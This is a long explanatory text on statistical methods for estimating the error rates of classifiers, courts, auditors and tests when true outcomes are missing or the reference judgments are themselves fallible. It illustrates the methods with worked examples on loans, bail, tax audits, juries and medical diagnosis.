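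This result is robust to missing outcomes, but it is weak evidence that the score works less well for people with lower incomes. Squared error rises with the default rate, even for a score that assigns everyone the average risk. Such a score would produce the same two figures if 2.9% of the lower-income group and 1.9% of the higher-income group defaulted. The ranking scores, which don't depend on the default rate in this way, were almost equal (0.616 and 0.603).

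### Comparing two classifiers

Evaluators can sometimes tell which of two classifiers makes fewer errors even when they can't determine either one's error rate. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those 600 default. A proposed rule would refuse the same 400 applicants the bank refuses, plus 100 of the 600 it approves, including 60 of the 80 who default.

| | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Total errors |
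|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 80 | 0 to 400 | 80 to 480 |
| Proposed rule | 20 | 40 to 440 | 60 to 460 |

The proposed rule makes exactly 20 fewer errors, even though the two ranges overlap almost completely. Both rules refuse the same 400 people, so they make the same number of mistakes on that group, however many of them would have repaid. If we subtracted one range from the other, we would ignore this and conclude that the proposed rule could make anywhere from 420 fewer errors to 380 more.

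The answer becomes less certain if the proposed rule also approves 30 people whom the bank refuses now. Each of them removes an error by repaying or adds one by defaulting, so the overall change is between 50 fewer errors and 10 more. The proposed rule still makes fewer errors than the current one as long as fewer than 25 of the 30 default.

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) uses this cancellation to compare enrollment in a care program by doctors who used a risk score with enrollment by the score alone. The researchers measured how often each policy was right about the patients it left out, and they assumed a limit on how strongly unrecorded information could affect enrollment. Bounding the difference directly showed that the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. Bounding each policy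 separately settled the comparison only for patients aged 65 and over. The data were a synthetic version of about 48,000 patient records, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about the program.

Cancellation also helps explain a result from Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,891 cases there in which researchers randomly chose whether a judge would see a risk score's bail recommendation. A false positive here is a demand for cash bail from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can count these, but random assignment makes the share of people who would behave without cash bail about the same in both groups. If the judge correctly releases 20 more people per 1,000 after seeing the score, false positives must have fallen by 20 per 1,000. In the actual trial, the recommendations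 made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors.

The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, but its data still limit how well the score could have done. In the 943 cases without a recommendation, the judge demanded cash from 89 people for whom the score favored release without cash, and released 195 people without cash for whom the score favored demanding it. Even if all 89 would have behaved, using the score alone would produce more false positives than the judge did unless at least 106 of the 195 (54%) misbehaved. A rate that high is unlikely, because only 25% of people in the trial were linked to a new crime and 18% missed a court date. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the score alone would produce substantially more false positives.

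### When one rule is better whatever the missing outcomes

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez ask when the data are enough to show that some alternative is better than an existing rule. They fill in every missing outcome with the existing rule's decision, which makes that rule right about every unseen case. If an alternative still makes fewer errors, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were. This is because unseen cases on which the two rules agree add the same number of errors to both, and the alternative is already counted as wrong on the rest, so a different outcome there could only help it.

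Suppose a bank's software refuses all 100 applicants of a certain kind, but loan officers overrule it for 60 of them, and 57 repay. The most favorable assumption for the software is that the other 40 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing everyone would produce 57 errors and approving everyone 43, so approval is better by at least 14 errors. If the officers had approved only 50 applicants, of whom 48 repaid, the same assumption would give 48 errors for refusal and 52 for approval, and it would be unclear which was better. For a single kind of applicant, we can be sure that reversing the existing rule would reduce errors only if the rule's visible errors exceed half of all cases, including the unseen ones.

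The paper's full problem involves two groups, and the alternative must not widen the gap between their rates of positive decisions. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that if the existing rule falls short even under the outcomes most favorable to it, a single alternative reduces errors in both groups whatever the true outcomes are. They also calculate the largest reduction that any such alternative can guarantee to both groups. If the existing rule does not fall short under those favorable outcomes, the data can't rule out that it is already one of the best available.

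Such a proof could matter in court because American employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect. But the method counts both kinds of error equally, and it requires some visible good and bad outcomes for every kind of case. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data.

### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

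A hospital can't tell whether to buy the test if it knows only that the sensitivity is between 17% and 98%. This objection is as old as the method. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often too conservative.

Defenders reply that a narrower answer has to come from either more data or more assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) points out that a wrong assumption can't invalidate Manski's original bounds, because they use only the data. It also warns that very tight bounds may reflect a mistaken model rather than informative data. If an analyst reports 80% and the worst-case range is 17% to 98%, nearly all the precision comes from the assumption about unchecked patients, and the hospital should know that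 before it relies on the figure.

Even fairly narrow bounds may not settle a decision. Suppose the hospital's current test has a sensitivity of 70%, and an otherwise identical new one has a sensitivity between 68% and 88%. A hospital that wants the best guaranteed result will keep the current test. One that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will switch, because the new test could be at most 2 percentage points worse but as much as 18 points better. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) concludes that no decision rule is best by every such standard.

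Wide bounds are still useful for deciding which cases to check next. If doctors checked the remaining 20 positives and found 16 ill, the range for sensitivity would change only from 17%–98% to 18%–98%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 720 unchecked negatives, so the hospital should spend its money on checking some of them.

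## Random checks and accidental experiments

The hospital in the last section had 720 unchecked patients with negative tests, and their illness rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose it picks 120 of them by lottery, checks them, and finds nine ill. Only chance determined who was in the sample, so 7.5% is a fair estimate of the rate for all 720, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. If the hospital also checks the 20 remaining positives and finds 16 ill, it can estimate the test's sensitivity at 73%, with an interval of 61% to 83%. Without the lottery, the range was 18% to 98%. The calculation needs no assumption about how doctors normally choose whom to check, although patients who decline the check would reintroduce some selection.

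### Where to spend the checks

When errors are rare, most of the cases checked in a simple random sample are easy ones. A stratified sample divides the cases into groups, checks a random sample from each, and weights each group's results by the group's size. For a fixed number of checks, the estimate is most precise when each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. This rule is called Neyman allocation. If a fraction p of a group is ill, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is 50%.

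Suppose a larger hospital has 10,000 patients with negative tests and can afford 500 checks. It sorts the patients by predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected illness rate | Size × standard deviation | Checks | Found ill | Estimated number ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 1% | 796 | 266 | 3 | 90 |
| Medium | 1,500 | 10% | 450 | 150 | 15 | 150 |
| High | 500 | 50% | 250 | 84 | 42 | 250 |
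| Total | 10,000 | | 1,496 | 500 | 60 | 490 |

Each checked low-risk patient represents 30 people, and each checked high-risk patient represents 6. With these weights, an estimated 4.9% of the 10,000 patients are ill, compared with 12% of those checked. A simple random sample would need about 1,000 checks to be as precise.

The expected rates are guesses. Bad guesses make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, unless a guess is zero, which would give that group no checks.

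### Rare errors

If a classifier is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the chance that 3,000 random checks find no errors is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who finds no errors in 3,000 checks can therefore put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 0.1%. When the checks find no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of checks, so showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks. Measuring the rate takes more checks than showing that it is below a given limit. A standard error equal to a tenth of the rate requires finding about 100 errors, which takes about 100,000 checks if the rate is 0.1%.

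Much smaller samples could settle some of the disputes in earlier sections. If investigators could establish the truth about 300 randomly chosen convictions for violent crime, they would expect to find about 12 errors at the 4.1% rate estimated for death sentences, and probably none at Cassell's 0.031%. Establishing the truth is difficult, however. Harris County's laboratory and Virginia's DNA tests came closest to such a check, because they examined cases that nobody had singled out as doubtful.

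### Machine labels and human checks

Software can label every record cheaply, but its mistakes bias the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct this bias with a small sample of verified labels:

estimated rate = average prediction over all records + average of (truth − prediction) over checked records

This is the doubly robust formula from the section on reweighting, except that the evaluator knows each record's chance of being checked and doesn't have to estimate it.

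Suppose software reads 100,000 medical records and marks 6.2% as missed diagnoses. Experts check a random 1,000 of them, of which the software marked 60. The experts find 48 missed diagnoses, including eight that the software overlooked. The software therefore overcounted by 12 in 1,000, so the corrected estimate is 6.2% − 1.2%, or 5.0%. Its standard error is 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for an estimate from the experts' labels alone. Without the software, experts would need to check about 600 more records to get the same precision.

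Inaccurate software can make the result less precise than using the experts' labels alone. If it had disagreed with the experts on 100 records instead of 28, the standard error would have been about one percentage point. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by multiplying the predictions by an automatically chosen weight. A weight of zero leaves out the software's predictions, and a weight of one gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 0.46 percentage points.

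The method requires the checked records to be a random sample of the same population. It also requires the software to be independent of those records, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) specifies, because software trained on them would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) applied such methods to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in grants to American universities was for research. A rule-based program and three language models labeled all 121,070 distinct grant descriptions, and people labeled a sample of 651. Eight ways of predicting the human label gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the human labels, the totals were within $0.4 billion of one another. Agreement among the language models was weak evidence that they were right, because all three differed from the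 human label on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent.

Koomullil also tested rules for choosing which descriptions people should read next. The most efficient rule in theory is Neyman's, applied to single descriptions, which bases each one's chance of being read on the money involved and how wrong the prediction is likely to be. In a replay with a budget of 100 human labels, a version that used its first labels to learn where the predictions failed cut the typical error by 42% compared with sampling by money alone. The reduction was only 9% to 36% when a single reader's labels, or the majority's, served as the truth. The pure rule did worse than sampling by money when the predictions were poorly calibrated, and its confidence intervals were too narrow unless every description had a minimum chance of selection.

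Better sampling could not resolve disagreement among the readers. The estimated total varied by $3.93 billion, or 2.7 times the sampling interval, depending on whose labels Koomullil used.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a stratified random sample of individual tax returns in its National Research Program. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the results for 2014 and 2015. About 65% of people with income from their own unincorporated business underreported it, by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% overreported it. The audits moved 37% of people who had reported losses or no income into a higher income group.

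Ordinary audits can't provide such figures, because the IRS picks returns that look suspicious. It judges one of its selection systems mainly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that produce no additional tax. This is a false discovery rate, so it doesn't measure cheating on returns that the IRS leaves alone. Random audits cover those returns too, and the IRS uses the results to update its selection models. These audits show, for example, that people misreport about 1% of income that an employer or other third party also reports in detail, but 55% of income subject to little or no such reporting.

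The no-change rate is also a poor measure for the returns that are audited. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, an audit counts as producing a change if the taxpayer fails to answer the IRS's letters, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. A system designed for a low no-change rate may therefore select people who don't answer letters over people who cheat. GAO also found that some of the system's risk scores had not been updated since 2001.

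Examiners can still make mistakes on randomly selected returns. The IRS compares examiners with one another and raises the detected amounts to what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. This adjustment increased the estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The estimate is still too low if every examiner misses the same schemes, and too high if the strictest examiners see violations that aren't there. In a small trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers flagged different problems than regular examiners did on the same returns, which suggests that the regular examiners share some blind spots.

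The program has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021 because the IRS had fewer resources. The sample used to include more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500. All else equal, that more than doubles the standard error of estimates for this group. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, the IRS chose 2,500 because a model predicted large tax changes. Only the other 1,500 came from a random draw in which any return could be selected. The results also take years to appear. The IRS published its estimates for 2014–2016 in October 2022.

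### Random loans

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), by Kozodoi and colleagues, uses a random sample from a company making small loans in Spain. The lender gave 1,967 customers loans without scoring them. Of these customers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it approved in the usual way.

These two figures are almost enough to complete the table of errors. Kozodoi and colleagues report that the lender historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. The calculation below assumes that the random and ordinary loans came from the same mix of applicants.

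| | If it approved 20% | If it approved 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 73% | 84% |
| False positive rate (good borrowers refused) | 64% | 28% |
| Miss rate (defaulters approved) | 12% | 24% |

The lender was right about most of the people it refused, but it also refused somewhere between a quarter and two-thirds of those who would have repaid.

Researchers also used the sample to test methods for evaluating scoring models. An estimate based on approved borrowers was off from the model's true ranking score by 0.123 on average, and reweighting did no better (0.128). The method that fills in outcomes for refused applicants was off by only 0.011.

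Kozodoi and colleagues don't report what the random loans cost, but we can make a rough estimate from their profit analysis, which assumes an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% and a loss of half the amount due on each default. On those figures, the higher default rate cost about $59 per loan, or $117,000 for the whole sample, compared with the same number of ordinary loans. They estimate that better evaluation would add about $29 to the profit on each loan. If a random sample raised a lender's profit by that much, it would pay for itself after about 4,000 loans.

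A lender can reduce the cost by randomizing only among borderline cases. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a South African company that charged an annual rate of 200%. Loan officers divided rejected applicants into hopeless and marginal cases, and a computer then randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The additional loans appeared profitable, though less so than ordinary ones. The experiment provides no information about the applicants the officers considered hopeless. Even in the marginal group, the officers approved only 53% of those the computer selected, so the repayment records again cover people an officer had picked.

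### Patients held as dangerous

Some of the best evidence comes from events not planned as experiments. New York kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a prison hospital after his sentence for assault ended in 1961, because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that the state had denied him equal protection. The state then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to civil hospitals, without asking whether psychiatrists thought each one was safe.

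If "dangerous" is the positive class, moving the Baxstrom patients out of secure hospitals tested a large group of positive decisions at once. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that over about four years, only 26 of the 967 patients (2.7%) went back to a secure hospital, and 20% of a sample had any record of assault. Of 121 sampled patients who spent time in the community, 21 were arrested and nine convicted over an average of 28.5 months. The psychiatrists' false discovery rate was therefore about 80% if one recorded assault counts as dangerous, and 97% if only a return to a secure hospital does.

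These figures don't show how the patients would have behaved if the state had freed them. At the end, half were still in civil hospitals, where staff could prevent or overlook violence. The patients also averaged 47 years old at transfer and had spent about 14 years in secure hospitals, so a psychiatrist who had once been right about a young man could have been wrong about him by 1966. The 26 who returned averaged 33. Steadman himself warned that the group was not typical of new patients.

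The psychiatrists may have had some ability to recognize risk. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, and only 6% of them had a recorded assault. But the men in this group were about 10 years older, which could explain much of the difference.

### The collapse of an auditor

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies until the accounting scandal at its client Enron destroyed it. From late 2001 its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors betting on falling share prices all had strong reasons to look for hidden problems in these companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this sudden scrutiny to estimate how likely corporate fraud is to be discovered in normal times.

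They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies, and the scrutiny exposed all of their misconduct, then

normal discovery probability = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

The published results imply that 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, compared with 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34. For securities fraud that auditors exposed, the ratio is 0.29, but this is based on only seven former Andersen clients and 14 other companies. Combining the two measures gives 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two-thirds of misconduct normally stays hidden.

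Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, the clients were no more suspect than other companies. In 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly in how often misconduct came to light.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed everything is less plausible, but if it is false, even more fraud stays hidden than estimated. The estimate could instead be too high if nervous new auditors demanded corrections that others would have considered unnecessary. If 10 of the 51 corrections were of this kind, the ratio for corrected accounts would rise from 0.34 to 0.42.

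The study's best-known result is that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. It comes from dividing the 3.4% whose alleged fraud led to a lawsuit by 0.33. The ratio for such lawsuits was 0.47, which would give 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer 0.33 because the new auditors had no role in finding some of this misconduct, such as undisclosed price-fixing. This in effect assumes that the scrutiny exposed only about 70% of the misconduct. The 10% is also an estimate of alleged fraud, since companies settled these cases without a verdict.

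### When is it acceptable to randomize?

Random checks are easiest to defend when they leave the original decision in place unless it proves wrong, as audits and DNA tests do. Even these checks burden people who did nothing wrong. GAO's *Tax Administration* describes efforts to limit that burden when the IRS reviewed about 47,000 returns for 2001. Officials must also be able to prove that the selection was random. In 2022 the press reported that the IRS had picked two of President Trump's rivals, James Comey and Andrew McCabe, for its random audits. The Treasury's inspector general found faults but no political motive, as the title of Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* indicates. An agency can guard against suspicions of bias by fixing the selection method in advance and letting outsiders repeat the draw.

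Releasing detained defendants at random would put other people at risk. In the invented bail court, 17% to 50% of the defendants whom the strict judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. Freeing 100 of them by lottery would lead to 17 to 50 cases of misconduct, and the resulting estimate would still have a margin of error of 7 to 10 percentage points. The court could limit the lottery to people with low predicted risk, but it would then learn nothing about the others.

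Random denial is harder to justify. Detaining someone who would otherwise go free, or refusing an applicant a loan the bank would otherwise make, harms that person and hides an outcome that would have been observed. Random denial can show how detention or refusal affects people, but not how often the original decisions were wrong.

In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, which did not involve a lottery, the Court objected that the state had denied Baxstrom procedures it gave to other people facing commitment, and had left the choice of hospital entirely to officials. A detainee who lost a release lottery could make a related complaint, that nothing about him explained why he stayed in jail while a similar person went free. A court could reply that both had the same chance and that the lottery left nobody worse off than the usual rules, but it could not say this to someone it had detained at random.

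Consent is a problem even when the lottery offers a benefit. Karlan and Zinman's applicants did not know that chance had affected the decisions on their loans. Those selected by the computer were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry, but they also reported more depression and stress. Telling applicants about the lottery might have changed who took the loans or how they repaid, but the harm an expensive loan can do to a borrower is a strong reason to tell them.

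Evaluators can often avoid randomizing the decision itself. Courts already assign cases to lenient and strict judges almost at random, and the trial in Dane County randomized only whether the judge saw a recommendation. A lender can keep its random loans small, or use a live model that approves a few extra applicants near the cutoff. These alternatives provide little evidence about people every decision maker would refuse or detain. New York learned about such a group only because a court ordered a change that the state's psychiatrists had opposed.

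## When the reference verdict can itself be wrong

Examiners can misjudge cases even when the cases are selected at random. Some exonerated prisoners are guilty, the line between Goldman classes is sometimes unclear, and tax examiners overlook income. If the classifier is rarely wrong, even a few such mistakes in the reference verdicts can outnumber the classifier's errors.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill. A test detects 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 who are well, so its miss rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 1%. A specialist then examines everyone and correctly diagnoses all 100 ill patients, but also mistakenly diagnoses 99 well ones, and these mistakes are independent of the test's results.

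| | Specialist finds illness | Specialist finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 91 | 98 |
| Test negative | 108 | 9,703 |

The test appears to miss 108 of the 199 patients the specialist called ill, or 54%. The specialist was right about 99% of all patients, but 98 of those 108 apparent misses are well people whom the test classified correctly. The measured false positive rate is still 1%.

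Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the general rule that ignoring a reference standard's false positives inflates the new test's miss rate, and ignoring the standard's misses inflates the new test's false positive rate. For example, computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig similarly warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right.

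The measured miss rate is instead too low if the specialist and the test make the same mistakes. If the specialist had overlooked the same 10 ill patients as the test and made no other errors, the measured miss rate would be zero.

### Inferring errors from agreement

A latent class model treats the truth as unobserved and every judge as fallible. It estimates how often each judge is wrong from how often the judges agree. The basic version assumes that errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among cases of the same true class, a mistake by one judge does not change the chance of a mistake by another.

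Take two reviewers who are each right with probability p, whatever the true class. Both are right in p² of cases and both are wrong in (1 − p)², so

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If the two reviewers agree on 82% of cases, each reviewer's accuracy, p, could be either 90% or 10%, because two reviewers who are each wrong 90% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 90% of the time. To conclude that p is 90%, the analyst has to assume that the reviewers do better than guessing.

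Real judges differ in accuracy and make two kinds of error, misses and false positives. Hui and Walter showed that two tests are still enough to estimate these error rates if both are given to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population's table of results supplies three independent numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: each test's miss rate and false positive rate, and the share of ill people in each population. Each test's error rates must be the same in both populations.

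The method was tried on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results for 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a Missouri sanatorium. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the established test and 3.1% for the new one. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the established test missed 3.0% and the new one 3.3%, close to the estimates.

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) handles questions with more than two possible answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's, and scores every observer against it. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the scores and answers stabilize. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, astronomers have used the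 Dawid-Skene model to classify images.

### When judges share mistakes

In the next table, two reviewers each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

| Cases both get wrong | Cases on which they disagree | Agreement | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 82% | 10% |
| 30 | 140 | 86% | 7.6% |
| 60 | 80 | 92% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

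The estimate is right only in the top row, where the errors are independent. In the other rows, the formula counts shared mistakes as correct answers. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons for shared errors in medicine: tests may measure the same substance, or they may all work better on severe cases. In court, a convincing liar can fool both the judge and the jury.

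Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes two studies in which researchers could compare a latent class model with a trusted standard. In one, they gave 666 people three hearing tests. In the other, they asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different ways, about failing or near-failing grades, and checked the answers against the registrar's records.

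| | Miss rate against the standard | Miss rate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Ever got a D or F? | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Ever got an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| What was your worst grade? | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The model was least accurate on the two questions that a graduate could answer falsely in the same way twice. Someone who had forgotten a D, or preferred not to mention it, would probably leave it out both times.

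Spencer builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax to explain why such error estimates tend to be too low. Fitting the model yields the hidden classes that best account for the judges' agreement, and these may not match the true classes. If the judges' answers depend on the truth only through the hidden classes, and each judge identifies those classes at least as well as chance, the real error rates are at least as high as the model's estimates.

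Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, caution against using the approach in practice because its estimates have no basis when the tests' errors aren't independent. More complex models allow for correlated errors, but they need more data. Three tests in one population provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns in the basic model.

### Judges and juries

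In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided more than 3,500 criminal jury trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The table leaves out hung juries.

| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
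| Both convict | 65.6% | 64.1% |
| Both acquit | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Jury acquits, judge would convict | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Jury convicts, judge would acquit | 2.3% | 5.5% |

Judges and juries agreed in 80% of the older trials and 77% of the newer ones. If they had decided at random, with the same conviction rates, they would have agreed in 62%.

When a judge and jury disagree, one of them must be wrong. They disagreed in 23% of the newer trials, so whichever was less accurate overall erred in at least half of that, or 11.5% of trials. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) uses the agreement formula to allow for trials in which both were wrong, which raises the figure to 13%. The same calculation gives 11% for the 1950s trials. Spencer treats these as minimum error rates for juries, assuming that judges are at least as accurate on average and that the two don't tend to err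 on different cases.

The 13% figure combines places with very different error rates. Agreement was 89% in Phoenix's county and 64% in Washington, which the same formula converts to error rates of about 6% and 23%. Washington's rate may be higher because prosecutors there take more doubtful cases to trial, rather than because its juries are worse.

Spencer fitted a latent class model to 271 of the newer trials to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals. The model also used the judge's and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was.

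| | Jury | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts that were wrong | 17% | 12% |
| False positive rate (innocent defendants convicted) | 25% | 37% |
| Miss rate (guilty defendants acquitted) | 14% | 2% |
| False discovery rate (convictions that were wrong) | 10% | 13% |

(The paper's summary puts the jury's overall error rate at 15%, which matches a slightly different version of the model.)

By these estimates, juries wrongly convicted about 7 defendants in every 100 trials and wrongly acquitted about 10. *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (Spencer, 2007) contrasts this ratio of 1.4 wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction with the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

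The false positive rates are fragile. Only about 28% of the defendants were innocent according to the model, and the jury's false positive rate of 25% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. In five trials, the jurors rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway. Dropping those trials lowers the jury's rate to 17%.

An earlier analysis by Joseph Gastwirth and Michael Sinclair gave a very different answer. They applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s, using the two crimes as the two populations, and estimated that juries convicted 0.9% of innocent defendants. The standard error was 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be well above 10%. For judges, the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

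It is also unclear what the model's hidden class represents. Judges and juries should acquit a guilty defendant if the evidence is weak, so their agreement to acquit may be mistaken for a sign of innocence. Some of the estimated wrongful convictions could then be convictions of guilty people on inadequate evidence, which makes the 10% hard to compare with the 4.1% estimated for death sentences. Eisenberg and colleagues found that judges were willing to convict on weaker evidence than juries, so many disagreements may be about how much proof is enough rather than what the defendant did.

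The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and the four courts were not a random sample of American courts. Spencer wrote that the estimates are "no basis for action other than future studies". But the disagreement rate doesn't depend on a model, and it is high enough that either judges or juries must have been wrong in more than a tenth of those trials.

### Estimating errors that nobody has found

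Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists devised it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many of them turn up in a later catch.

Suppose two teams independently review the same closed cases. Team A finds 60 errors and Team B finds 50, with 20 in common. Team B therefore found a third of the errors known from Team A's review. If it found a third of all errors, the total is

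60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The teams found 90 different errors between them, which leaves 60 unseen. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 110 to 190, accounting for sampling error alone.

The calculation assumes that each team is no more likely to find an error the other team found than one the other team missed. This is doubtful if some errors are easier to spot than others. The next table has the same counts of 60, 50 and 20, but the true number of errors is different.

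| | Errors | Found by Team A | Found by Team B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Subtle | 180 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 220 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

There are now 220 errors, and 130 of them are unseen, not 60. The teams work independently within each row, but both find the obvious errors more easily, so their lists overlap more than they would if all errors were equally easy to find. An analyst who could sort the errors by difficulty would correctly estimate 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 obvious errors and 30 × 30 / 5 = 180 harder ones.

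Wrongful convictions would probably produce this kind of bias, because surviving DNA makes an error easier for any reviewer to find. The estimate also excludes errors that neither team could ever find.

The estimate is too high if reviewers avoid each other's cases. If Team B had skipped half of the errors Team A had already found, it would have found 40 errors, 10 of them also on Team A's list, for an estimate of 240. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If 10 errors on each team's list are false alarms, and none of these appears on both lists, the correct calculation is 50 × 40 / 20, or 100 instead of 150.

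### Outcomes that never happen

Every method so far assumes that there is a fact to discover. After doctors withdraw life support, there isn't one.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Of the 1,068 with usable outcomes, 726 regained consciousness and survived to leave the hospital. In the other 1,429 cases, either doctors limited treatment or the patient had another fatal problem, such as organ failure. If treatment had continued for everyone, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 29% to 86%.

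Three to five experts reviewed a summary of each of the 1,429 cases. They chose one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. The researchers converted the answers into probabilities, averaged them for each patient, and trained models that gave these averages different weights.

| Weight on experts' estimates | Ranking score, known outcomes | Average squared error, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
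|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three models rank the patients with known outcomes equally well, so an evaluator who looked only at that ranking would see no difference between them. But for the other patients, the estimates from the model trained only on known outcomes differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. That model had learned from a group in which 68% recovered, while doctors often stop treatment because they think recovery is very unlikely.

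Both models that used the experts' estimates came closer to the experts' views, but they gave worse probabilities for patients with known outcomes than a constant guess would. Giving every such patient a 68% chance of recovery would produce an average squared error of 0.218, which is lower than either model's error. The models did worse partly because they also counted each known poor outcome as 8 or 32 cases. The heavily weighted model also gave low chances of recovery to nearly all the patients with unknown outcomes, including those whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

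The last column measures agreement with the experts, not accuracy. Latent class models can't convert agreement into accuracy, because the experts may disagree about a recovery that was truly uncertain. Asking the same experts to estimate recovery for patients with known outcomes, without telling them those outcomes, would show whether they are generally too pessimistic. It might not show whether they are too pessimistic about the patients whose treatment stopped.

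### AI labels with errors related to the outcome

Researchers increasingly use language models to label large collections of text and then treat the labels as facts. The harm from labeling errors depends on which records the model mislabels as well as on how many.

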